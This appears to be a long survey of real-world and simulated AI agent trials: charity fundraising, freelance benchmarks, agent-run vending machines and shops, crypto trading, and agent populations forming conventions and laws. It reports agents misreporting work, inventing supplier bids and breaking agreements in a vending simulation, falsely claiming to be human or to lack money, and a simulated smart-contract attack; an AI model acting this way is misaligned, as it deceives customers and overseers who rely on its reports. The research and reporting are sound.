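Both of those teams had a technical goal and a quick way to check progress. The AI Village, which the non-profit AI Digest has run since April 2025, gives agents from several companies much looser goals. Each agent has its own computer, and the agents share a group chat that the public can read. The organisers set a new goal every few weeks.

The first task was to choose a charity and raise as much money as possible for it. Four agents set up a fundraising page and social media accounts, and in about 30 days they raised roughly $2,000, mostly for Helen Keller International. For much of that time viewers could write to the agents, and some gave useful advice. Many donors presumably gave because they were interested in the experiment, so unknown agents with the same skills might have raised much less.

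Later the agents had to write a story and share it with 100 people in person. They held an event in a San Francisco park, and 23 people came. The agents had affected the real world, although a human volunteer ran the event on site. During the planning, OpenAI's o3 referred to a nonexistent contact list of 93 people, and the other agents spent hours trying to find it or work with it, whereas a group of people might have asked sooner who had last seen it.

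Agents also failed in more ordinary ways, such as reporting work they hadn't done, losing track of which document was current, or clicking in the wrong place and then saying the website was faulty. AI Digest found that by late 2025 newer models made things up less often and stayed on task longer. The models, goals and amount of outside help in the Village keep changing, so it isn't a controlled experiment, and we can't tell how much better a single agent would have done. It is still useful because it shows problems that a programming test would hide. If a compiler agent believes something false, a test will probably fail within minutes, but the Village had no similar check to show the agents that the contact list was imaginary.

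### Which parts of coordination agents do themselves

Agents can divide work without help if it comes in many separate pieces, as Carlini's did with failing tests. Cursor's planners also decided what the pieces were. In both projects, though, people designed the team by trial and error and stepped in when the design stopped working. In the July 2026 incident, by contrast, agents organised themselves without people designing the team.

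Carrying a project's state from one session to the next depends on both the agents and the scaffold. The agents write usable notes about what they have done and what remains, and the scaffold stores the notes and points each new session to them. The notes can pass on mistakes as easily as facts, so a long project also needs some outside check on their accuracy.

Agents are good at resolving conflicts between two pieces of text, and they merged thousands of changes to the compiler with little trouble. They were much worse, at least in 2025, at resolving conflicts between two plans, which requires each agent to say what it intends, keep to it and remember what the other said. The successful projects mostly avoided this problem, because Carlini's agents planned only as far as the next bug and Cursor's workers left the planning to others.

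People still choose almost all of the goals. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that by mid-October more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four agents at once, and over a tenth at least 16. But Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* says that the researchers rarely used agents for high-level planning. OpenAI's staff attributed the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra mostly to people. However, some of those who worked on pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a model, had developed ideas jointly with OpenAI's Codex agent, and one said that it had suggested important ones.

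## Trials with paid work, businesses and money

In 2023, Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed a new version of the Turing test in which an AI has to turn $100,000 into $1 million. A machine passes the original test if people mistake its conversation for a human's. In Suleyman's version, the AI would think of a product, plan an online business, find a manufacturer and put the item on sale (Fortune, 2023). He allowed "a few months", according to Information Age, and Language Log's *Touring the Turing Test again* notes that he was interested in programs that need minimal human intervention.

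There is no public record of an agent passing. Suleyman expected AI to create and sell products autonomously within two years, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind founder proposes a new kind of Turing test*. In January 2026 he still called the test the next big milestone to watch for, and added that the AI must make the money legally, according to Agarwal's (2026) *Can AI take $100,000 & legally turn it into $1 million*. The closest real trial used the same stake. In spring 2026, Andon Labs, which tests AI by giving it businesses to run, gave an agent named Luna $100,000 and a shop in San Francisco. After four months Luna was down $62,000, according to Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*.

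Failing Suleyman's test is weak evidence of what an agent can do, because most people would fail it too. Growing tenfold in four months requires growth of about 78% a month. An agent could run a sound business for years without coming near that rate, while a reckless agent might reach it by luck. The test also mixes several abilities that are easier to judge separately.

| Ability | What people provide | What the agent has to do |
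|---|---|---|
| Paid tasks | The customer, the instructions and the price | Produce work that the customer accepts |
| Sponsored business | The starting money, a legal owner and usually the physical work | Choose what to sell, set prices, deal with customers and take in more than it spends |
| Independent income | Almost nothing after the start | Find a source of income, pay its own costs, keep the money and reinvest it |

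### Freelance projects

The best evidence on paid tasks comes from *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark made of old freelance jobs. The researchers recruited 358 freelancers from Upwork, a website where clients hire people for remote work, and bought samples of their past jobs. They excluded 21 of Upwork's 64 categories of work, for example because the work was physical, its results took time to appear, or a judge couldn't easily inspect it in a web browser. They also excluded jobs that required a team or conversations with the client. After more filtering, and after adding some work from elsewhere, they had 240 projects in 23 categories, including architecture, animation, game development and data analysis. The median project had taken a freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200.

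An agent gets the client's instructions and files and must produce the finished work. Three people then compare the agent's work with the freelancer's version and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work. The score is the percentage of projects that pass.

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, scored 2.5%. The judges found about 46% of the agents' work poor and 36% incomplete, and about 18% had corrupt or unusable files. One common failure was a video that lasted eight seconds instead of the eight minutes the client had asked for. The agents did best at editing audio, making logos and advertisements, writing reports and programming interactive charts. Manus's successes were worth $1,720 out of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%, so it had mostly succeeded on the cheaper projects.

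Thirteen months later, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, against about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. To see what this change could mean for a client, suppose a freelancer charges $200, an agent's attempt costs $20 and checking the result costs $8. The client tries the agent first and hires the freelancer if the agent's work isn't good enough. At a success rate of 2.5%, the average project costs $223, which is $23 more than hiring the freelancer directly. At 41.3%, it costs about $145. Trying the agent first saves money if it succeeds more than 14% of the time, and the best agents passed that rate between the two dates.

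The benchmark's measure of savings, autoflation, is based on the cheapest acceptable version of each project, whether a freelancer or an agent produced it. It doesn't count the cost of failed attempts or of checking which attempts failed.

Higher scores also depend more on the judges, who spent an average of 11 minutes assessing each piece of work. They agreed with each other 94% of the time, but they rejected almost everything, and two judges who each accepted a random 3% of projects would agree just as often. Mazeika and colleagues did audit every success, and they expected agreement to fall as agents' work became more complex.

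Other benchmarks are a poor substitute for trials on freelance projects. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, put Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly level on its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). The earlier GPT-6 Astra was only five points behind Fable 5.2 on the index, or about four months of progress at the recent rate, yet it completed half as many freelance projects. So we can't assume that GPT-6.2 Astra would also score about 41% on them.

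Fable 5.2's result is strong evidence that an agent can do a large share of well-specified freelance work, but weak evidence that an agent could make a living as a freelancer, because somebody else had already found the client, agreed the price and written down everything the agent needed to know.

### Simulated vending machines

Running a business involves many small decisions whose effects appear weeks later. *Vending-Bench* (2025), by Andon Labs founders Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson, tests whether agents can handle such decisions by having them run a simulated vending machine. Claude 3.5 Sonnet managed the machine well in its best run. In its shortest run, it couldn't stock the machine, searched for a support team that didn't exist and emailed a notice that it was closing the business. When the simulation kept charging fees, it sent an emergency complaint about them.

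The newer version, described in Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, lasts a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who want refunds. The score is the agent's final bank balance, averaged over five runs. Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy could reach about $63,000, and Epoch reports that even the top models finish with only a small fraction of that.

In another version, where several agents compete, Claude Opus 5 set a record with an average final balance of $11,182. But TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that the model invented bids from suppliers, broke agreements with rival agents and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds. A real business that did this would owe its customers refunds and might be sued, so part of the profit existed only because the simulation didn't enforce those debts.

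The most useful comparison for an agent is with a simple program. *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 20 simulated vending machines, a shared warehouse, 1,372 possible products and 40,000 yuan, and let them trade for 180 days. It estimated customer demand from the sales records of 99 real machines. Each restocking visit cost 35 yuan, and stock could expire. The study ran each model three times and compared it with a program that followed standard stock-control formulas.

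| Manager | Final assets, in yuan | Growth per dollar spent on the model, in yuan |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 309,000 | 1,117 |
| Simple program | 211,000 | (no model) |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 148,000 | 7,023 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 134,000 | 31,010 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 103,000 | 3,235 |
| Kimi K3 | 92,000 | 1,920 |

All 15 runs of the vending business made money, but four of the five models did worse than a program that can't read email. A profit may only show that the business is easy, and the only way to tell whether the manager is good is to compare it with another manager. GPT-6.1 Sol beat the program in all three of its runs, which is much better evidence of skill.

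The last column could mislead an owner. DeepSeek's model earned the most per dollar because it cost only about $3 to run for the whole 180 days, while GPT-6.1 Sol cost about $240. But GPT-6.1 Sol made about 175,000 yuan (roughly $25,000) more, so it was worth the extra $237. Growth per dollar matters more when profits are small or when an owner can run many cheap copies.

The weaker agents often failed to learn from experience. Kimi K3 bought the same bundle of 21 products six times, though it already had 2,158 units of one of those products in the warehouse. GLM-5.3-Flash tried to put 16 units in machines when it had only three, corrected the mistake, and made the same request again five days later. In 13 of the 15 runs, assets grew more slowly late in the trial than early on. The exact profits matter less than these comparisons because Shi and colleagues chose the profit margins themselves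 and couldn't check how real customers would respond to price changes.

### Shops with real customers

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs had an agent run a shop from a small fridge in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the first phase, in which Claude Sonnet 3.7, under the name Claudius, ran the shop for about a month and lost money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish drink that costs $15 online, Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind. It also sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, told customers to send money to an account that didn't exist, and gave a discount to Anthropic employees, who were nearly all of its customers. For about a day, it claimed to be a person wearing a blue blazer.

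People did a lot of the work. Andon Labs stocked the shelves and secretly acted as the wholesaler, and Claudius's emails never reached the outside world. Claudius therefore didn't have to deal with a real supplier who might ignore or cheat it.

By August 2025, Andon Labs had seven vending machines in the offices of several companies, with total sales of over $14,000. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) says that none had made a meaningful profit, even though staff regularly stepped in. One agent sold $50 of store credit for $1. When a customer asked for a thousand of these, the agent let him pay the $1,000 bill with the credit he was buying. It also agreed to sell a Tesla Cybertruck for $1. It eventually calculated that its special offer would bring in $40 and cost about $493,000, asked Andon Labs for guidance and cancelled the orders.

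The second phase of Project Vend went better. According to Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025), loss-making weeks had largely disappeared by the end of the year, and Claudius had machines in San Francisco, New York and London. Anthropic had switched to newer models but had also changed the scaffold. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, and it had to research prices and delivery times before making an offer. Anthropic counts these forced checks among the most useful changes. Anthropic also added a chief executive agent, which cut discounts by about 80% but approved special treatment for customers eight times as often as it refused.

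Staff still checked every purchase, delivered the goods and rescued the agents from bad decisions. They stopped one contract that would have broken a 1958 US law against trading onion futures, and told Claudius that it couldn't hire a security officer at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. Customers had also grown tired of asking for discounts, which helped profits even though the agent hadn't improved. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) recalls that when Wall Street Journal reporters got their own machine, they talked it into giving away all its stock. Anthropic gives no figures for staff time or model costs, so the profits in the profitable weeks may not have covered either.

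Petersson now thinks the vending machine problem is nearly solved. In June 2026 he said he doubted that humans could do much better (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*). That is hard to reconcile with his company's estimate that people could do far better than the top models in the simulation, although a small office fridge may leave less room for skill. Around the same time, about 25 Fortune journalists gave an Andon Labs agent orders for a conference. It refused to buy firearms and wasn't fooled by a forged letter, but it lost track of several orders, recorded purchases it hadn't made and then bought everything the night before the conference.

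### A boutique and a café

Luna's shop, Andon Market, is a harder test because it has to pay rent and attract strangers. Andon Labs signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave Luna a bank card and two employees, later three. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the founders care more about finding where the agent fails than about making money from retail. They may therefore tolerate mistakes that an ordinary owner would correct.

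Luna interviewed job candidates, and it found painters online, gave them instructions by phone, paid them and left a review. But when the shop was new, it had no sign, no price tags and far too many candles, according to The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026). Luna approved every request for time off, even when that forced the shop to close, and answered 27 late arrivals with some version of "no worries". In August it dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after someone reminded it of the lateness policy it had written, as Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*.

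The shop had lost about $13,000 by late April. bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian summary of a Bloomberg report, adds that Luna estimated the shop needed to bring in about $500 a day to break even. If that means sales, the estimate looks too low. If goods cost the shop half of what customers pay for them, sales of $500 leave $250, which covers only the daily rent. Luna must then have left out wages, or somebody else was paying them.

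Some of the sales also came from curiosity. *On Running a Real Business*, written in Luna's voice 13 days after the shop opened, acknowledges that the AI angle brings people in once, but the shop itself has to bring them back. SFGate's visitor found no customers there in September.

Andon Labs had an agent called Mona run a café in Stockholm. It dealt with the permits and staffing well enough for the café to pass a labour inspection. But it ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove, and 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes to replace the fresh ones in sandwiches (Willison, 2026). Early coverage was enthusiastic, such as PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026), which appeared in mid-May. The Hustle's *What happens when your AI boss is kinda dumb?* reports that by then the café had spent most of a budget of over $21,000 and sold about $5,700 of food and drink. These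 figures don't show a boom, but they also don't prove that the café would have kept losing money, because new cafés usually spend heavily at first.

In both places, Andon Labs is the legal employer and guarantees the workers' pay. In San Francisco, it also obtained the permits and handles personnel matters. One employee, Kaia Rivera, told the New York Times that she has to "boss the boss" more than in a normal job because Luna forgets things. She therefore does the manager's job for part of the day, though her wages are presumably counted as the cost of a shop assistant.

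### Money without a sponsor

Reports of agents getting rich by themselves mostly involve cryptocurrency, because software can hold it without a bank. The best-known case is Truth Terminal, a chatbot with a social media account. In 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen gave it $50,000 in bitcoin. Later that year a stranger created a joke currency called GOAT, the chatbot promoted it, and the coins people had sent to its wallet were soon worth more than $1 million on paper. The chatbot's posts affected the price, but people gave it the bitcoin, created GOAT and sent it the coins, and the chatbot's creator, Andy Ayrey, oversaw the account. Thousands of joke currencies fail for each one that succeeds, so a single success is also weak evidence of skill.

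An earlier attempt had a similar problem. In March 2023, the writer Jackson Fall told GPT-4 to act as an entrepreneur called HustleGPT, gave it $100 and carried out its instructions. The project soon received money, but much of it was investment from people who had read about the experiment rather than income.

Trading contests give cleaner evidence, because each agent starts with the same amount and trades at the same prices as anyone else. In October 2025 the company Nof1 started a contest called Alpha Arena, in which six AI models each had $10,000 to trade cryptocurrency for just over two weeks. Qwen3 Max gained about 22% and DeepSeek's model about 5%, while the other four lost between 30% and 63%. Overall, the six models lost more than a quarter of their combined $60,000.

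The models chose their own trades, so luck is a bigger concern than human contribution. If none of the six had any skill, and their returns varied by chance around zero with a standard deviation of 40%, at least one would still gain 22% or more about 87% of the time. That much variation is plausible for bets made with borrowed money on volatile currencies. To show skill, a winning model would have to repeat its result over many separate periods and earn more than it would have by buying and holding the same currencies.

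Payments between agents are easier to verify because a blockchain records them, but they can be misleading. If two agents each pay the other $1 a thousand times, the record shows $2,000 of commerce, though neither agent is any richer. One Moltbook agent did earn a real dollar for a real service, a review, but a person had presumably put the money into the buyer's account.

There seems to be no well-documented case of an agent that earned money from willing customers, paid for its own computing and kept going for months without a sponsor. GPT-5's $218 profit from attacking smart contracts was simulated, and in reality it would have been theft. The AI Village's agents raised about $2,000, but donors gave it to charity. Anyone whose agent had found a profitable trade would have a reason to keep quiet, though, so the lack of public cases is only moderate evidence that none exist.

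### Accounting for human help

Suppose someone announces that an agent made a profit of $500 in a month by selling phone cases online. The accounts might look like this.

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Sales | $3,000 |
| Cost of the goods | −$1,800 |
| Cost of running the model | −$700 |
| The announced profit | $500 |
| 20 hours of human help at $40 an hour | −$800 |
| Actual result | −$300 |

Even if the owner paid no one for those 20 hours, they count as a cost because the owner could have spent them on something else. The business would break even with 12.5 hours of help and make $300 with five.

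Several other items can turn a loss into an apparent profit:

- Gifts, investments and loans aren't sales. Neither is a rise in the price of a coin that the agent hasn't sold and perhaps couldn't sell without pushing the price down.
- Stock is worth what customers will pay for it. *AutoVend* values unexpired stock at what it cost, which is reasonable for soft drinks that sell every day, but would be generous for Luna's candles.
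- Refunds that the agent owes are a cost even if it ignores the complaints.
- Free rent, free legal advice and a free employer all need a price.
- Failed attempts count. If an owner starts ten agents, and one makes $500 while nine lose $100 each, the owner has lost $400.

One-time work is harder to price because its cost per shop depends on how many shops use it. If an engineer spends 100 hours building the scaffold, that costs $4,000 at the same rate, and a shop earning $300 a month would need more than a year to recover it. If 40 shops use the scaffold, the cost is $100 each.

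Profit and independence should also be assessed separately. A business could pay for 20 hours of human help and still be profitable and a good investment, even though its agent couldn't run it alone. Another might need no help and lose $50 a month. To support a claim of autonomous earning, the accounts should show a profit after all costs and list the hours of human help and what the person did. The type of help matters because someone who spent five minutes stopping an illegal contract may have saved the business, while an hour of carrying boxes is little evidence of the agent's judgement.

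### Why break-even matters

An agent that loses $300 a month can run only as long as somebody wants to pay for the experiment. If it makes even a small profit, its owner has a reason to start another agent and can use the profits to help pay for it. A fairly small change can be enough to make an agent profitable. In the example, halving the cost of the model would turn the $300 loss into a $50 profit.

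How fast such a business could spread depends mostly on how much a copy costs. If a new shop costs $5,000 and makes $500 a month, all of which the owner reinvests, the number of shops grows by 10% a month. It doubles about every seven months, so one shop becomes about 30 in three years. An online business might make the same $500 a month but cost only $500 to copy. The number of copies could then double every month, and one would become 4,096 in a year.

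Competition limits how many copies of an agent business can stay profitable. Four thousand agents selling the same phone cases would compete for the same customers until the profit disappeared, and a trading strategy usually stops working when enough people use it. Human businesses face the same limit, but they also have to find and train managers, whereas an owner can copy an agent's instructions and scaffold immediately. We should therefore expect the first reliably profitable agent businesses to spread quickly within their niches, even if each niche is small.

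Anthropic warned in its first *Project Vend* report that many agents based on similar models could go wrong for the same reasons. It added that criminals could use money-making agents to finance other activities, and that an AI able to upgrade itself and support itself financially would be a new kind of economic and political actor.

### Where the law still requires a person

A profitable agent would still need someone to own its business. Software isn't a legal person, so it can't own a company, sign a lease as a tenant or employ anyone. American banks generally have to identify the people behind a company before opening an account for it, and the US tax authority requires the name of an individual responsible for the business. Luna can use a bank card because Andon Labs is responsible for the account.

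Contracts are more flexible. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which almost every US state has adopted, software can form a contract even if no person reviews the terms, but the contract binds whoever uses the software. Owners also can't escape responsibility by blaming the agent. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its chatbot gave him wrong information about a discounted fare, rejecting the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

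A cryptocurrency wallet avoids some of these requirements, since anyone or anything with the secret key can move the money. An agent could use one to rent computing power from a seller who doesn't ask who the customer is. But exchanges that convert the currency into dollars usually do ask, as do most landlords, employers' insurers and large suppliers. For now, an agent without a sponsor could operate most easily in the part of the economy that uses only cryptocurrency.

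These rules limit what an agent is allowed to do more than what it is able to do. A person who signs the forms once and then ignores the business isn't managing it. An agent could therefore show that it can run a company long before any law lets it own one, although the owner could still close the account.

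## Laboratory populations and the rules they form

Agents that run businesses for human sponsors have few chances to make rules for one another. Researchers can create those chances in a simulation, run it many times and change one thing at a time. But researchers also decide what the simulated agents can do, and a group that chooses from a few options it was given can look more inventive than it is.

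### A convention among 24 agents

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, tested whether agents could agree on a name without a leader. Their naming game works like this:

1. The population has 24 agents, all running on the same model. Software picks two of them at random.
2. Each agent sees a list of ten letters and picks one without knowing what the other will pick. The software shuffles the list for each agent at every meeting.
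3. If the letters match, both agents gain 100 points. If they differ, both lose 50.
4. Each agent gets a record of its last five meetings, including both players' choices. The software then picks another pair.

The prompt describes a game between two players and never mentions a population. At first, two random choices match one time in ten, so each agent loses an average of 35 points per meeting. But with three of the four models tested, the whole population was using a single letter by about the 15th round, and the fourth model took longer. Populations of up to 200 agents also reached agreement.

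Agents nearly always repeated their letter after a match and switched after a failure. In a version with only two letters, Q and M, Llama 3.1 agents repeated their letter after 99.4% of matches and switched after 97.3% of failures. A letter that gets ahead by luck appears in more matches, so more agents keep it, until everyone uses it.

Some letters won far more often than others, even with models that had shown no preference in their first choices. In the two-letter version, Llama 3.1 chose M 50.8% of the time in its first meeting, which is not significantly different from half. By the third meeting the figure was 56.3%, because the model reacted differently to mirror-image experiences. An agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M next 85% of the time, but one that had played Q against M and then M against Q chose Q only 45% of the time. Further meetings amplified the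 difference, and in 40 runs with the related model Llama 3, M won every time. A developer who asked single agents to choose a letter would not have found this bias.

The researchers then took populations that had already agreed and added agents that always used the other letter. In a similar experiment with people, a committed minority of about 25% was enough to overturn a convention. With the models, the share needed ranged from 2% (one agent in 48) to 67%, depending on the model and the letter. Llama 3.1 populations even abandoned the weaker letter without any committed agents. So we can't assume that an agent convention will be about as stable as a human one.

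### When copies agree

Two copies of one model can give the same answer without coordinating. Suppose a model picks the first name on a list of ten 70% of the time and otherwise chooses evenly among the other nine. Two copies that have never interacted will match about half the time, compared with one time in ten if every name were equally likely. Flint Ashery and colleagues found an extreme case when they let Llama 3 agents choose from the whole alphabet. The population always settled on A, which most agents would have picked without interacting.

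Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, ran a naming game in which every agent saw the names in the same order. Conventions seemed to form without any negotiation. When each agent saw the names in a different order, seven of eight models still formed conventions but took 1.5 to 2.5 times as long, and the eighth no longer formed them reliably. The shared order therefore accounted for much of the speed, though most of the models could coordinate without it. This is less of a concern for the original experiment, which shuffled its lists from the start.

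The original experiment used only one model at a time. A stricter control would mix models from several companies, since their default choices are less likely to coincide. Researchers should also report how often agents with empty memories make the same choice, because only agreement above that rate has to be explained by coordination.

### Imitation as the first explanation

Training text includes constitutions, minutes of meetings and a large literature on cooperation games, so we should consider imitation before invention.

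*Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (Barrie and Törnberg, 2025) makes this case against the naming game. Barrie and Törnberg showed the game's instructions to 14 models and asked what the setup resembled. Most recognised it as a coordination game and said that a player should repeat a choice that had worked, and many predicted that the players would converge. The agents might therefore be reproducing what they had read about such games.

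Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, answered that the models they asked all thought they were facing a single opponent. If agents kept using the first letter that succeeded, different pairs would settle on different letters and the population would never agree. A memorised script also wouldn't explain why a committed minority can change the outcome.

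The reply is convincing about the population, because the training text contains no rule that agents should choose M over Q. It doesn't show that the agents invented the habit of repeating what works, and Flint Ashery and colleagues accept that the agents may already have had it. A convention that relies on a habit learned in training still affects everyone who deals with the group, but it is less surprising.

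Unfamiliar pay-offs can help distinguish imitation from reasoning about the game. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split 100 points, and if the other rejects the offer, both normally get nothing. Bin Tareaf changed the rules so that rejecting an offer earned the responder 40 points, which makes it sensible to refuse anything lower. Only one of 12 models set its threshold for accepting offers correctly, and it was the only one trained to reason at length. All 12 were small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card, so larger models might do better.

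Another useful test is to tell agents which round is the last, because a habit of cooperating should weaken in that round. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, found that Qwen 2.5 agents cooperated more when a game had no fixed end, but didn't contribute less in a round they knew was the last. They seem to have responded to the kind of game without working out what to do in each round.

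### Shared resources, taxes and elections

In 2024, Giorgio Piatti and colleagues built GovSim, in which agents share a fishery, a pasture or a limit on pollution. What remains after each round doubles, up to a maximum. If a lake holds 100 tons of fish, the group can take 50 tons every round forever. If it takes 60 every round, the lake recovers to only 80, then 40, and is empty in the third round. Even the best model kept the resource going in fewer than 54% of its runs. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) attributes most of the failures to agents failing to work out the long-term effects of what they took. GovSim's agents could discuss limits but had no way to enforce them, so they could form only norms.

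Project Sid, which the company Altera ran the same year, put up to about 1,000 agents into the game Minecraft. For its tax experiment, the researchers wrote a constitution that required 25 agents to pay 20% of their goods into a shared store. They made three other agents campaign for or against the tax and had another organise votes on amendments. The agents generally paid, and they paid less after anti-tax campaigns led to amendments. This is evidence that agents can follow a written law and respond when it changes, but the researchers had supplied the tax, the constitution and the roles. Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) note in *Emergence World* that Project Sid ran for only four hours and used models from one company.

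*Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) added elections to a GovSim fishery. Four candidates proposed policies, and whoever got the most votes led the group for the next round. Groups with elected leaders survived 128.6% longer than groups with none and had 55.4% higher welfare, measured by total catch.

However, the researchers had written the candidates' personalities, which strongly affected the results. In the main GPT-4o runs, groups scored 179 on welfare with elections and 118 without a leader. Groups scored 221 under a permanent leader instructed to favour the group, and 101 under a permanent competitive leader. Elections were therefore useful mainly for avoiding bad leaders. The leaderless groups also had no member instructed to favour the group, so some of the apparent benefit of elections may have come from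 the personalities.

### Will agents punish?

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gave agents a way to enforce rules, which neither the campaigners in Minecraft nor the elected leaders had. In each of 15 rounds, seven agents chose between a group that allowed sanctions and one that didn't. Members of the group with sanctions could spend a token to give another member one token or take away three.

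| Players | Average contribution, out of 20 | Time in the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, in an earlier experiment | 18.3 | 93% by the end | 1.66 |
| Llama 3.3 | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0.00 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 |

Llama 3.3 agents contributed as much as people did but punished very little. Rewards may have kept them cooperating, or they may have been inclined to cooperate from the start, in which case the sanctions made no difference. Several models trained to reason at length contributed little and benefited from what the others contributed. All these models are now old. Teo's Qwen agents did punish, but often the wrong targets, and cooperation didn't improve.

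Even without penalties, agents can also share a view of what members should do. In *Behavior is Not Enough*, Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2026) had 12 agents contribute to shared pots for 20 rounds and privately asked each one what contribution was typical and what was acceptable. The agents' answers grew more alike, and agents that had given less than they called acceptable tended to give more in the next round. This is better evidence of a norm than matching behaviour alone. But asking the questions raised contributions by 0.6 to 1.4 points out of 10, so the measurement partly created the norm. The group could exclude members with bad reputations, but fewer than 1% of agents were excluded.

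Some experiments come closer to self-government. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025), agents propose norms in words, vote to adopt one and choose whom to punish. The researchers still supply the voting procedure and the power to punish.

### Laws that run as code

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026), agents write the laws themselves. Five agents share a fishery for up to 12 rounds, and each needs seven units of fish per round to survive. After each catch, they hold a discussion and can propose laws written as short programs. Software tests each proposal, the agents vote, and any law that wins a majority runs automatically in every later round. A law can limit catches, fine members, move savings between them or expel someone.

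When fish were plentiful, all members avoided starvation for the full 12 rounds in 30 of 40 runs with laws and 21 of 40 without. If laws had no effect, a difference like this would arise about 3.5% of the time. But Rehm made six such comparisons, and correcting for that raises the figure to 21%, so the benefit is plausible but not well established.

In the harshest version, the lake eventually supplies only 28 units per round, enough for four agents, so the group has to save in advance or lose a member. Laws made almost no difference to survival. Agents often proposed expelling a named member, but only 1.6% of those proposals passed.

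Rehm then put one expulsion law to the vote in different forms. It passed 8% of the time when the ballot showed who would be expelled immediately, and 55% of the time when the expulsion would happen later and the ballot named nobody. Most voters in the second case mentioned the expulsion in their reasons, so most had noticed it. In a separate test, agents were asked to approve their own removal when fish were scarce. They agreed 91% of the time after a sentence about duty to the community, and 2.5% of the time after one about self-interest.

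The agents' decisions thus depended heavily on text that a person had written. Similarly, in *Artificial Institutions* (2026), changing the rules of exchange in a market, while keeping the same agents and pay-offs, altered results about as much as a large change of model family. *Law in Silico* (2025) can start a simulated society with no laws, but the researchers still provide separate modules to legislate, judge and enforce. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) adds that many economic experiments have only two agents and a fixed way of interacting.

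### Five small worlds

Akkil and colleagues gave agents much more freedom. They ran five simulated towns of ten agents each for 15 days. Four towns each ran on a different model, and the fifth mixed all four. Every town started with the same constitution and had jobs for its agents and a town hall where proposals passed with 70% of the vote.

| Town | Alive at the end | Share of votes in favour | New constitutional articles |
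|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 98% | 32 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 55–85% | 12 |
| Mixed | 3 | About 55% | 15 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | High, on few proposals | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | No votes | 0 |

These figures come from one run per town, though Akkil and colleagues report that repeated runs looked broadly similar. The 98% approval among ten copies of Claude could reflect careful agreement, or the copies may simply favor one another's proposals. Approval was much lower in the mixed town, which fits the second explanation, but that town also had more crime than Claude's and lost most of its members.

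The researchers didn't measure whether agents obeyed the 32 new articles, and there is some reason to doubt that they did. The starting rules banned deception, yet the Claude town had 18 confirmed cases of agents pleading for credits by falsely claiming to have none. The town had no recorded theft, violence or arson.

### Replacing members and keeping track of authority

An institution has to last while its members change, but hardly anyone has tested whether rules made by agents do. No town in *Emergence World* gained a member. The mixed town approved a new agent and published a welcome letter, but the agent never appeared.

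The letter M would probably survive the replacement of agents, since a newcomer that fails to match usually switches to its partner's letter. Strategies for cooperating may be harder to pass on. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment by Vallinder and Hughes that kept the more successful half of a population in each of ten generations and let the survivors advise the newcomers. Cooperation rose with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, didn't rise reliably with Gemini 1.5 and fell with GPT-4o. New agents might have become more cooperative anyway, so the experiment needed a comparison group without selection.

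Written notes don't fully solve the problem. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) found that all six models tested lost knowledge at each handover, mostly because each agent wrote its note from the previous note. Agents that could read the original record recovered most of what was lost. A group that wants its rules to last should keep their full text and the record of past decisions, so that newcomers can read the originals instead of repeated summaries.

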